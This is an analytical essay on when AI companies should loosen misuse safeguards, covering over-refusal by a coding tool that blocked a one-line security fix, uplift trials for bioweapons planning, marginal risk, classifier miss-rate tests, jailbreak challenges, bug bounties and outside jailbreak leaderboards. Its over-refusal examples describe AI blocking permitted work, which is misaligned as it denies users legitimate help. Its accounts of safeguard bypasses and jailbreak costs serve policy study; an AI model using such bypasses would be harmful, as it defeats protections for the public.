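The usual reply is that attackers can get the same help from models without safeguards. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), the software engineer Herman Õunapuu described asking Anthropic's coding tool to look for security problems in his own product. It found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. He could have applied for an exemption, which he pointed out criminals don't do. Applying would have meant showing identity documents, giving up any exemption from data retention and waiting several business days, with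 no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

This is a single angry account, but its point is serious. If an unguarded model is just as good, a block prevents little harm, but legitimate users also lose less from it. Õunapuu got his fix, so he lost time and patience. Good alternatives reduce both H and B, and whether they favour relaxation depends on which falls further. For ordinary bug fixing, an attacker probably loses as little as the defender does, so the block mostly causes annoyance. For the most advanced biology, Anthropic says its capability assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. The reply fails there if that is true, but the case for the block would weaken a great deal if it stopped being true.

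A company that keeps a block can still lift it next month, but it can't undo the harm that follows from lifting it. The value of being able to decide later, with better information, is called option value.

Suppose lifting a block would bring legitimate users 2 units of benefit a month for a year. There is a 10% chance that the change is harmful, in which case it brings no benefit and causes a loss. The company can lift the block now or wait three months. While it waits, it could run a test that shows for certain whether the change is harmful, or do nothing.

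| Illustrative expected value | Lift now | Wait and test | Wait without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm (a loss of 100) | 11.6 | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| Harm the company can soon stop (a loss of 5) | 21.1 | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Waiting to lift a block is the best choice only if the harm would be irreversible and the company uses the time to learn something. If the company could soon stop the harm, it does better to lift the block now and watch for harm. If it waits without testing, it faces the same risk three months later, and its users have gone without the benefit in the meantime. A company that defends a block as a precaution should therefore be able to name the test it is running and say when the result is due.

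A company can also use the time to build a better classifier, which lowers both kinds of error. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). SSP-Bench found that stricter models tended to be stricter with everyone, so the evidence is mixed. Still, the audit gives some reason to doubt that reducing over-refusal always leads to more harmful answers.

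The argument for waiting also depends on the existing rule being a sensible default, but the company may have set it without much evidence. Anthropic's launch block on biology, for example, covered questions about blood tests because the classifier was still imprecise, not because the company had found them dangerous. Demanding strong proof of safety before unblocking each harmless topic would have prolonged a restriction meant to be temporary.

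A fairer standard would depend on why the block exists. If a company blocked something because tests showed the model could help with a weapon, it should need evidence at least as strong to lift the block. If it added a safety margin because its tools were crude, better tools may justify narrowing the margin, as long as the company also checks what minor jailbreaks could then reach. If nobody recorded a reason, the company has to assess the risk afresh, because neither a rule's age nor its strictness is evidence that it works.

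### Rules that can never loosen

Another argument for a higher bar doesn't depend on irreversibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic had reworded some of the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. For new biological weapons, the revised threshold depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise, and Mowshowitz worried that this left out other routes to the same harm.

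He accepts that rules should sometimes be loosened, because a company that could never loosen a rule couldn't risk making it strict in the first place. But he thinks the bar for changing one should be "a lot higher than it is", especially when the company is responding to a pending event. He expects that when a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find some other way around it. He would rather see companies honour a threshold at some real sacrifice, even when they have come to think it is foolish, because a commitment they drop whenever it becomes inconvenient does little to restrain them.

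Mowshowitz was writing about thresholds for whole models, but both halves of his argument also apply to classifiers and usage rules. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a very broad biology block partly because it expected to narrow the block later. If the block had been permanent, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to choose a narrower one or delay the launch. Mowshowitz's worry about pending events applies when a company finds its cyber safeguard excessive in the week a rival releases a looser product. The company may be right, but its judgement is less trustworthy then than at other times. It can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what evidence would justify the change.

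Critics can fairly object that when a company keeps a foolish rule to protect its credibility, it harms people who never agreed to this, such as nurses or network administrators whose work the rule blocks. This seems a good reason to set the highest bar for changing rules that guard against catastrophe, where a broken commitment could matter most, and to let companies correct ordinary usage rules more freely.

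### OpenAI's image rules of March 2025

OpenAI's decision to loosen its image rules in March 2025 is an unusually clear case of a company arguing from the value of the uses its old rules had blocked. Its older DALL·E generators had technical blocks meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. The new generator, part of the GPT-4o model, could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could also generate hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, and the company became more permissive about borderline cases of violence and bullying. It kept its ban on sexual deepfakes and sought to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors. As a precaution, it also didn't allow users to edit uploaded photorealistic images of children, and it made the generator refuse requests for images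 in the style of a living artist.

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that staff shouldn't be the ones to decide what people may create, because after every launch they discovered uses they had never imagined. She objected to asking whether better memes were worth the risk that someone would use them to hurt people, because it means small everyday pleasures have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. She also mentioned "invisible graveyards", a phrase for the good things that never happen because a company was afraid of the worst.

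Refusals could also do harm. Earlier models had declined to make a person in a picture look heavier, or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that these features were offensive. For public figures, Jang preferred an opt-out list to having OpenAI decide who was important enough to protect. When a decision affected people under 18, the company chose the stricter option.

In terms of the cost rule, Jang was arguing that companies underestimate B and let vivid worst cases inflate their estimates of harm. The argument is persuasive for satire and memes, where most misuse would do limited damage. But she gave no estimate of either cost, and her point that staff can't predict the good uses of a new tool applies equally to misuse. She said OpenAI would watch what happened and adapt, which is a reasonable plan if harm shows up quickly and the company can stop it.

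OpenAI published tests of its safeguards. On prompts from outside testers, blocking prompts and finished images kept 95.5% of results within the rules but wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, those figures rose to 97.1% and 14.4%. For every 1,000 prompts that should be refused and 1,000 that should not, the extra layer would prevent 16 forbidden images and cause 85 wrongful refusals. It would be worthwhile only if a forbidden image did more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

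In *Fun with GPT-4o Image Generation* (2025), Mowshowitz called this a bad tradeoff in "a non-catastrophic area". He said percentages were largely beside the point, and that he would accept the extra refusals if they stopped the very worst images. OpenAI's other results weaken his complaint somewhat. On prompts resembling real use, the extra layer raised safe results and wrongful refusals by 0.3 percentage points each, so the tradeoff looks much better there than on the testers' prompts. His view of this case is consistent with his later demand for a higher bar on risk thresholds, because the worst outcomes in the two cases are so different.

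These tests all measured how well the system followed the new rules, so none of them could show that the rules were right. They counted a picture of a politician as a success if OpenAI had just decided to allow that kind of picture.

Critics mostly objected to the treatment of real people. BGR, a technology site, found the ease of making deepfakes the more troubling part of Jang's post. Kumar (2025), in *The Democratization of AI Image Generation*, wrote that the opt-out reversed the usual order of consent, since OpenAI would depict people first and leave them to object. An opt-out also protects only those who know about it. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) said that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. Kumar also described people faking receipts and photographs of car damage to defraud insurers. This harm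 has more to do with the generator's realism and legible text than with the rule on public figures, so it is weak evidence against changing that rule.

Seven months later the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's image generator depicted about half of them, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, depicted all of them. Google had recently loosened its own rules. OpenAI's block would have prevented less harm than it once did, because people could use these alternatives instead. But Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the centre who used to work in content moderation, objected that companies and politicians were together normalising something that would be very damaging if used maliciously. Comparing one company's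 rule with its rivals' rules would miss that kind of harm, because each company contributes only a small part of it.

OpenAI set a different rule for video. Its app Sora put living people into videos only if they had agreed, and CJR quotes the company's explanation that highly realistic video and audio raise concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. Historical figures had less protection, since the dead can't opt in or out. In October 2025, after Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter complained about how users were depicting him, OpenAI paused videos of King. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reports that the company now accepted that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. OpenAI reversed itself less than a month after releasing the app, but it couldn't retrieve the videos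 that people had already saved or shared.

Image generators have also become more capable since Jang made her case. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, warned that without safeguards, the model's greater realism could produce more convincing deepfakes. On prompts designed to elicit forbidden images, about 99% of the results were acceptable or caught by the safeguards. OpenAI also asked a bioweapons expert to examine images such as infographics about making dangerous substances, and the expert judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially help a novice. In response, the company applied a biological safety policy to all of the image model's inputs and outputs. The value of everyday memes is a good reason to allow pictures of politicians, but it is not a reason to let the same model draw those infographics.

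## Whether the blocked capability still adds risk

In the invented pathogen example, the decision depended on the chance that helping with a harmful request leads to harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A company can argue for relaxing a safeguard by showing that this chance is very small, either because the model is too weak to help much or because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. To support the first claim, a company measures uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. The second claim is about marginal risk, which is the risk a change adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible.

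### A trial of bioweapons planning

An uplift trial compares how well people with and without the model do the same task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The test group had Claude with its safeguards removed, so the trial measured what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed or the company lifted them. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

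| Group | Average score | Range | Multiple of control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | Not given | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 31% to 53% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 50% to 76% | 2.53 |
| Threshold for stronger safeguards | 70% | | 2.8 |

The ranges come from the reported margins of 11 and 13 points, and the 70% is 2.8 times the control score. A model at that level would need Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include real-time classifiers and tighter security against model theft. Sonnet 4 kept the lighter ASL-2 protections. Opus 4 also scored below the threshold, but Anthropic gave it ASL-3 protections.

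Anthropic did so because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that Opus 4 needed the protection. The trial's results support that caution because the threshold lies well inside Opus 4's range. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have put the model exactly at the threshold. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding. Sonnet 4 helped a little, but not enough to make harm more likely.

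OpenAI reasoned in the same way about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. By September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached it. For Opus 4 the question is still open, and Anthropic says it has significant uncertainty about how much risk the model poses.

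### What result would justify lifting the protection

A company that adds a safeguard because it can't rule out a danger should lift it only when it can rule that danger out. A second score of 63% for Opus 4 wouldn't be enough, even though it is below the threshold. Sonnet 4's result is closer to what the company would need. The top of its range is about 2.1 times the control score, well short of 2.8, and the specialists independently reached the same view.

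With a margin of 13 points, a model would have to average about 57% or less, or roughly 2.3 times the control score, for its whole range to stay below the threshold. Even that limit is correct only if the control score is exact. A larger trial would probably narrow the margin and let a model with a somewhat higher average pass. The company would also have to fix the threshold in advance and give participants the best available tools for getting work out of the model. Otherwise it could get a reassuring result by choosing a lenient threshold or testing the model badly.

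Anthropic already uses trials mainly to decide when lighter protection is enough. A new model that matches or beats Opus 4 on cheap automated tests gets ASL-3 protections without a trial. The company saves the expensive trials for models below the frontier, to determine whether the lighter ASL-2 protections are enough. This is a sensible use of money, since wrongly choosing ASL-2 could do more damage than wrongly choosing ASL-3.

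It also means that the most capable models may not have been tested in a human trial. Anthropic didn't run the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report, and listed Opus 4's result instead. In automated tests on one set of virology tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 against a threshold of 0.8, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.635. Scores like these are reason enough to keep a safeguard on Opus 4.6. If Anthropic wanted to remove it because the model gives little uplift, it would need a new trial, and the automated scores suggest that the trial wouldn't support removing it.

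### What a trial can miss

Every participant who used Opus 4 had at least one critical failure. A weapons project needs every step to work, so a plan that earns 63% of the marks may be no closer to a usable weapon than one that earns 25%. But the participants had only two days. A real attacker could spend months finding the mistakes and asking the model to correct them, which is the kind of sustained help that worries Anthropic most.

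The task was also a proxy, because companies can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen. They instead test planning, knowledge and safer laboratory procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to translate such results into how much Claude would help someone carry out a complex project from start to finish. One reason is tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to make a written method work. Someone who has never grown cells may fail even with perfect instructions. Experts disagree about how much this matters, and if it matters a great deal, a planning trial overstates the danger. Anthropic also doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be. A model that greatly improves a novice's plan might add little to a specialist's, or the specialist might be the only person able to use its advice.

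The wide margins suggest that the groups were small or that participants differed greatly in ability. A trial like this can distinguish a very helpful model from a nearly useless one, but it can't reliably detect a modest difference. This is a serious weakness when assessing biological risks, because Anthropic thinks even a relatively modest rise in the risk of an attack should be a high priority.

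Test results can go out of date even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing severe risks, treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do, since they keep finding better ways to prompt it and connect it to tools. The framework also calls for a new assessment when a change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers retrain it, means the old one no longer reasonably applies. A finding of low uplift should therefore come with a list of the conditions that would invalidate it.

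New models are a bigger problem because they can quickly make a judgement about risk out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced groups create novel biological or chemical weapons. The only measure it listed against that threat was to keep monitoring capabilities. Four months later it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, partly because of well-resourced attackers. If the company had relaxed a safeguard for all its models because of the February judgement, it would have had to restore it within months.

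### The choice of baseline

An uplift score also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. No plan can score more than 100%, so if better public tools raised the control score from 25% to 40%, the highest possible result would be 2.5 times the control. Even a very dangerous model could not then reach a threshold of 2.8. A company that kept the old threshold would seem to have shown that its models were safe, even though the higher control score guaranteed that result.

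OpenAI measures its models against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat compared with that baseline, so it can count as dangerous even if rivals offer identical help. Companies need this comparison to judge how dangerous the technology has become. To judge what a particular block still prevents, they need a comparison with today's tools, which measures how much one more source of help would add. A company that switches to today's tools when it wants to relax a safeguard should say so, because the model will nearly always appear to add less help.

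### From four kinds of weapon to two

Anthropic used to analyse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In February it limited this part of its risk analysis to chemical and biological weapons "for the time being". It explained that knowledge can speed up work on these two much more, whereas people trying to build nuclear or radiological weapons are held back by access to materials. By this reasoning, a model provides less uplift when the obstacle is getting materials such as enriched uranium, which it can't supply.

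Anthropic narrowed its analysis, but that doesn't mean it now allows more requests. The same report says that its Usage Policy prohibits uses involving all four kinds of weapon, and Anthropic says it is working with the US Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risks adequately. However, Anthropic trains its classifiers to target the uses of concern in its threat models, so a narrower analysis could eventually produce narrower classifiers. Running the same nuclear and radiological requests through the old and new classifiers would show whether this had happened.

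OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the group it tracks most closely to one for further research. OpenAI said it still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about these weapons and tests whether its models refuse to answer them. Google DeepMind's equivalent document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps all four kinds of weapon in scope.

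The point about materials is persuasive for an individual or small group trying to build a nuclear bomb. It is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material and don't need fissile material, and for a state that has fissile material but lacks the expertise. OpenAI gave the further reason that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That may well be true, but it explains why a company has little evidence and doesn't show that the risk is low. Neither company could justify lifting a refusal with this change alone.

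Within the remaining pair, Anthropic also puts pathogens that could cause a pandemic ahead of chemical weapons. It thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice before the damage became catastrophic. This ranking depends on how bad the outcome could get and how soon someone would notice the threat, not on whether the model can help. It could therefore justify a somewhat lower bar for relaxing chemistry safeguards even if uplift were the same in both fields.

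### What other models could already do in June 2026

In cybersecurity, companies can test marginal risk more directly by giving another model the same program and seeing whether it finds the same flaw. Anthropic did this after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

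The weaker models that could find the flaws described in the Amazon report included Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker almost no new capability.

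The comparison is good because it used the actual outputs in dispute and included models from other companies. But it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so it is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but doesn't say whether the other models had their usual safeguards on during the comparison. This matters because an attacker can't make much use of an ability that a rival's classifier blocks. Anthropic also had a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about the safeguards in general, but it isn't a separate finding about marginal risk.

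If marginal risk had been the only consideration, Anthropic could have left the classifier alone instead of tightening it. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers had lost Fable 5 for 19 days and then faced extra interruptions from the new classifier, because of a bypass that Anthropic thought involved only routine defensive work.

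The stricter classifier may still have been worthwhile as a condition of getting the model back. Anthropic now wants companies and governments to agree on a scale of jailbreak severity that takes into account how much more a bypass lets someone do than existing tools already allow. If they had agreed on one before June, the comparison with weaker models might have settled the matter in days. That comparison also supports some of the later loosening of cybersecurity safeguards, at least for finding flaws that other models find just as easily.

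### When another model is a real alternative

A company that relies on marginal risk has to show that attackers can use the alternative. OpenAI reported in September that Astra could find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put a second company close to the capabilities that made Mythos 5 exceptional in June. But OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Anthropic had pointed to Astra as a reason to drop its block on exploit writing, it would have been relying on a capability that most attackers couldn't access.

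The alternative also has to remain available. A rival can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, and an argument based on that model would then fail. An argument based on an equally capable open-weight model is much more durable, because people can keep copies of the published weights. The comparison must cover the whole class of requests the company wants to allow, because eight models reproducing one exploit doesn't show that they can write exploits in general.

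Cost and speed also affect how much risk a capability adds. Suppose a weaker model finds a given flaw in one attempt out of 50, and a stronger one finds it every time. The stronger model would let an attacker get through many more targets in a day, but a test that records only whether each model ever succeeds would show no difference between them.

### If every company reasons this way

Even a correct claim about marginal risk can be a bad guide if every company relies on it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and together they create a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe. Although the five are jointly responsible for that risk, each company's marginal risk is close to zero, because attackers would move to one of the other four if it alone restored its safeguard.

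Companies could also get into that position gradually. Suppose attackers can already get help worth 50 points on some scale, and every company considers an extra 5 points too little to matter. One company relaxes a safeguard, which raises the available help to 55. The next company uses 55 as its baseline and raises the available help to 60. After ten such decisions, attackers can get help worth 100 points, though no company added more than 5. If companies measured each change from a fixed starting point, they would notice the cumulative increase at the second or third step.

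Anthropic assesses both marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk, which is the risk there would be if all AI developers had models and practices similar to its own. In February it judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible on both measures. The Amazon bypass would probably also rate low on both, because if every model helped with that sort of bug finding, defenders would gain at least as much as attackers. The two measures would differ for writing working attacks on power grids. Once one company allowed it, a second could claim a low marginal risk, but the world would be far more dangerous if every model did it.

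A company can reasonably argue that its restraint achieves little if others don't share it. That is a good argument for ordinary bug fixing, as Õunapuu's experience suggests, but a much weaker one at the frontier, where so few companies have the most capable models that each one's decision affects what the others can cite to justify their own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before offensive cyber capabilities become widely available. If that is right, a company that relaxes its safeguards early because those capabilities are coming anyway shortens that period.

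### What the companies' rules say about rivals

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

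The conditions help somewhat, but they don't stop the drift described above. Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer keeps it from being the worst. If that developer has no safeguards, though, this condition lets OpenAI drop almost all of its own. The real limit is the requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk, and each company can pass that test while all of them together fail it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't attach the special conditions to that step. A rival's release could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

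This clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind routinely considers rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The passage sets no minimum and doesn't require a public notice when a release depends on this argument. The framework also recognizes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them, but it gives no guidance on weighing this against the first point. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers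 the April 2026 update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, which matters a good deal because the test is so flexible.

Until 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The policy argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it concedes that this situation hasn't yet arisen. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but isn't lowering any of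 its existing protections.

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known biological and chemical weapons, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This promise holds even if a competitor releases a model without safeguards. The policy makes no similar promise about cyberattacks by users, because they aren't one of the four dangers it sets thresholds for. Anthropic's firmest promise therefore covers the domain where a mistake could kill the most people, while it has more freedom over cyberattacks, where it has relaxed its safeguards the most.

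Anthropic also makes it harder to use the marginal argument for serious risks. If it finds that systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its contribution is small, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors' and an account of what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument is a major part of its reasoning, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

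Under other clauses, comparison with competitors can tighten safeguards as well as loosen them. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. Its promise is firmer for models capable of automating AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own models until its protections are at least as good. This promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case.

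## Showing that the remaining defences hold

When a capability is dangerous and attackers can't easily get it elsewhere, a company may still argue that it can relax a safeguard because its other defences would stop misuse. It then needs evidence of how well those defences will work after the change. That evidence can come from catch rates on harmful requests, attacks by experts, bug bounties and tests by outside bodies, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. But a shallow outside test can be worth less than weeks of attacks by the company's own staff.

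### Catch rates on held-out requests

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard stops. To measure it fairly, a company needs held-out requests, which it didn't use to train the classifier, because a classifier can catch familiar requests and still miss new ones.

The result depends heavily on which requests the company picks. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new biology classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of a virology test called VCT. They blocked 100% of the material from the company's own trial of attack planning. The two lower figures are less alarming than they look because both public sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions.

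The same classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised requests, but Anthropic produced all of these by applying known jailbreak techniques to just 25 biology questions, so the effective sample is much smaller. The result is little evidence of how the classifiers would handle other topics, and no evidence of how they would handle techniques that nobody had invented yet.

### How many extra misses to accept

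To show that a looser classifier is still good enough, a company has to run the old and new versions on the same harmful requests. If the old one catches 98% of one set and the new one catches 97% of a harder set, the new one may be better.

In 2025, Anthropic made a comparison of this kind using successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty. Its previous classifiers caught 93.1% of them and the new ones caught 98.3%. This test may overstate the new version's improvement, because the attackers had been looking for weaknesses in an early version of the system. A fairer test would include new attacks on both versions. Anthropic published no such pair of figures for the August 2026 biology update.

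The company also has to decide in advance how large a rise in the miss rate it would tolerate, which is called the margin. It can then run a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check whether a gentler treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. The company measures how much the miss rate rises under the new classifier and calculates a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true rise. The new classifier passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

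Suppose a company sets a margin of 1 percentage point and runs both classifiers on 1,000 harmful requests. The old one misses 20 and the new one misses 26. They both miss the same 12 requests, the old one alone misses 8, and the new one alone misses 14. The miss rate has risen by 0.6 points, and the uncertainty comes from the 22 requests on which the classifiers disagree:

standard error = √(14 + 8 − (14 − 8)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.47 percentage points

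95% confidence interval = 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.47 ≈ −0.3 to 1.5 percentage points

The new classifier fails because the true increase in misses could be as large as 1.5 points. The interval also includes zero, so the company could truthfully say it found no statistically significant increase, but that would be misleading because a small enough test will show no significant difference between almost any two classifiers.

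With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.3 to 0.9 points. The new classifier would pass, even though the test would give strong evidence that it misses more than the old one. It should pass, because the company decided beforehand to accept a small rise in misses in exchange for fewer wrongful blocks.

The cost rule can help it choose the margin. If a change lowers the false-positive rate by f, its benefit equals the harm from extra misses when the miss rate rises by:

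margin = (1 − s) × f × B / (s × q × L)

The break-even margin is the rise in the miss rate at which the added expected harm equals the benefit of fewer wrongful blocks. With the earlier invented figures, a harmful share of 0.1%, and a change that lowers the false-positive rate by half a percentage point, that margin is about 2.5 points for finding software flaws and 0.05 points for altering pathogens. To rule out a rise of 0.05 points, the company would need to test more than 7,000 harmful requests and find none that only the new classifier missed. Writing that many realistic and distinct requests about pathogens would be difficult and somewhat dangerous, so catch rates alone probably can't justify a relaxation there.

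As with marginal risk, small rises can add up over repeated updates, so the company should always compare the new classifier with the original, not with the previous version.

### Attacks by experts

Unlike a fixed set of requests, human attackers can adapt when a classifier blocks them. In red teaming, a company asks skilled people to try to get past its safeguards and records how long they take.

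Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active effort to get the last. The safeguards slowed attackers considerably, though they didn't stop the best ones.

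The successful answers also earned only about 70% as many points for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. The rules of the challenge probably explain some of that gap, since attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed.

As with the 3,000 hours of attacks on the 2025 prototype, though, the classifiers tested differed from the ones in Anthropic's products. They were larger and had a higher target false-positive rate, so the results can't show that a looser version is safe.

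### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report ways past a safeguard. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole domain. Anthropic calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled attacker $520 an hour if the work took 50 hours. By February 2026, it had raised the maximum to $45,000 and was averaging more than 100 active participants a month.

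Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers, to check that the new system is robust. This is very close to the test a relaxation needs, because people attack the new version before the public can use it.

If a bounty turns up no jailbreaks, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort participants put in. Suppose they spend 1,000 hours on a new classifier and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries happen at a steady rate, the company can be 95% confident that people like these would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. It can't rule out a jailbreak that takes 500 hours to find, and the users of a popular product could together put in 500 hours within a day of launch. A company that cites a bounty in which nobody found anything should therefore publish the hours and the reward along with the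 result.

Participants in Anthropic's programme also try to get the model to answer the same eight biology questions, and the company can train on their attempts. Its safeguards may therefore become better at blocking answers to those eight questions than to others. Before relaxing a safeguard, the company could add questions that no participant has seen.

Evidence of this kind is weaker in cybersecurity. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, though it is unusually open in that researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But few people will spend 50 unpaid hours on a jailbreak, so a lack of reports is less reassuring here than in biology. AI Frontiers adds that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks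 from their disclosure programmes.

### Tests by outside bodies

Outside testers have less to gain from a good result than developers do, and they can attack several companies' models in the same way. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A price is useful because anyone can compare it with what an attacker could afford.

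FAR.AI published this result nine days before Anthropic announced its looser biology classifier. It is good evidence about Fable 5's safeguards in July, but Anthropic couldn't use it to defend the August version. Any outside test goes out of date when a company changes the safeguards that the testers attacked.

Standing test programmes can help because they examine each new model as it is released. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers the safeguards of 54 models against chemical and biological misuse and gives the chance that a single attempt gets past them. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the chemical test and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed once within about 12 tries on Neon and 50 on Astra, though one success would still leave them far from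 having a weapon. Making that many attempts would not take long, so the strength of the defence depends heavily on whether the company notices the failed ones and bans the account.

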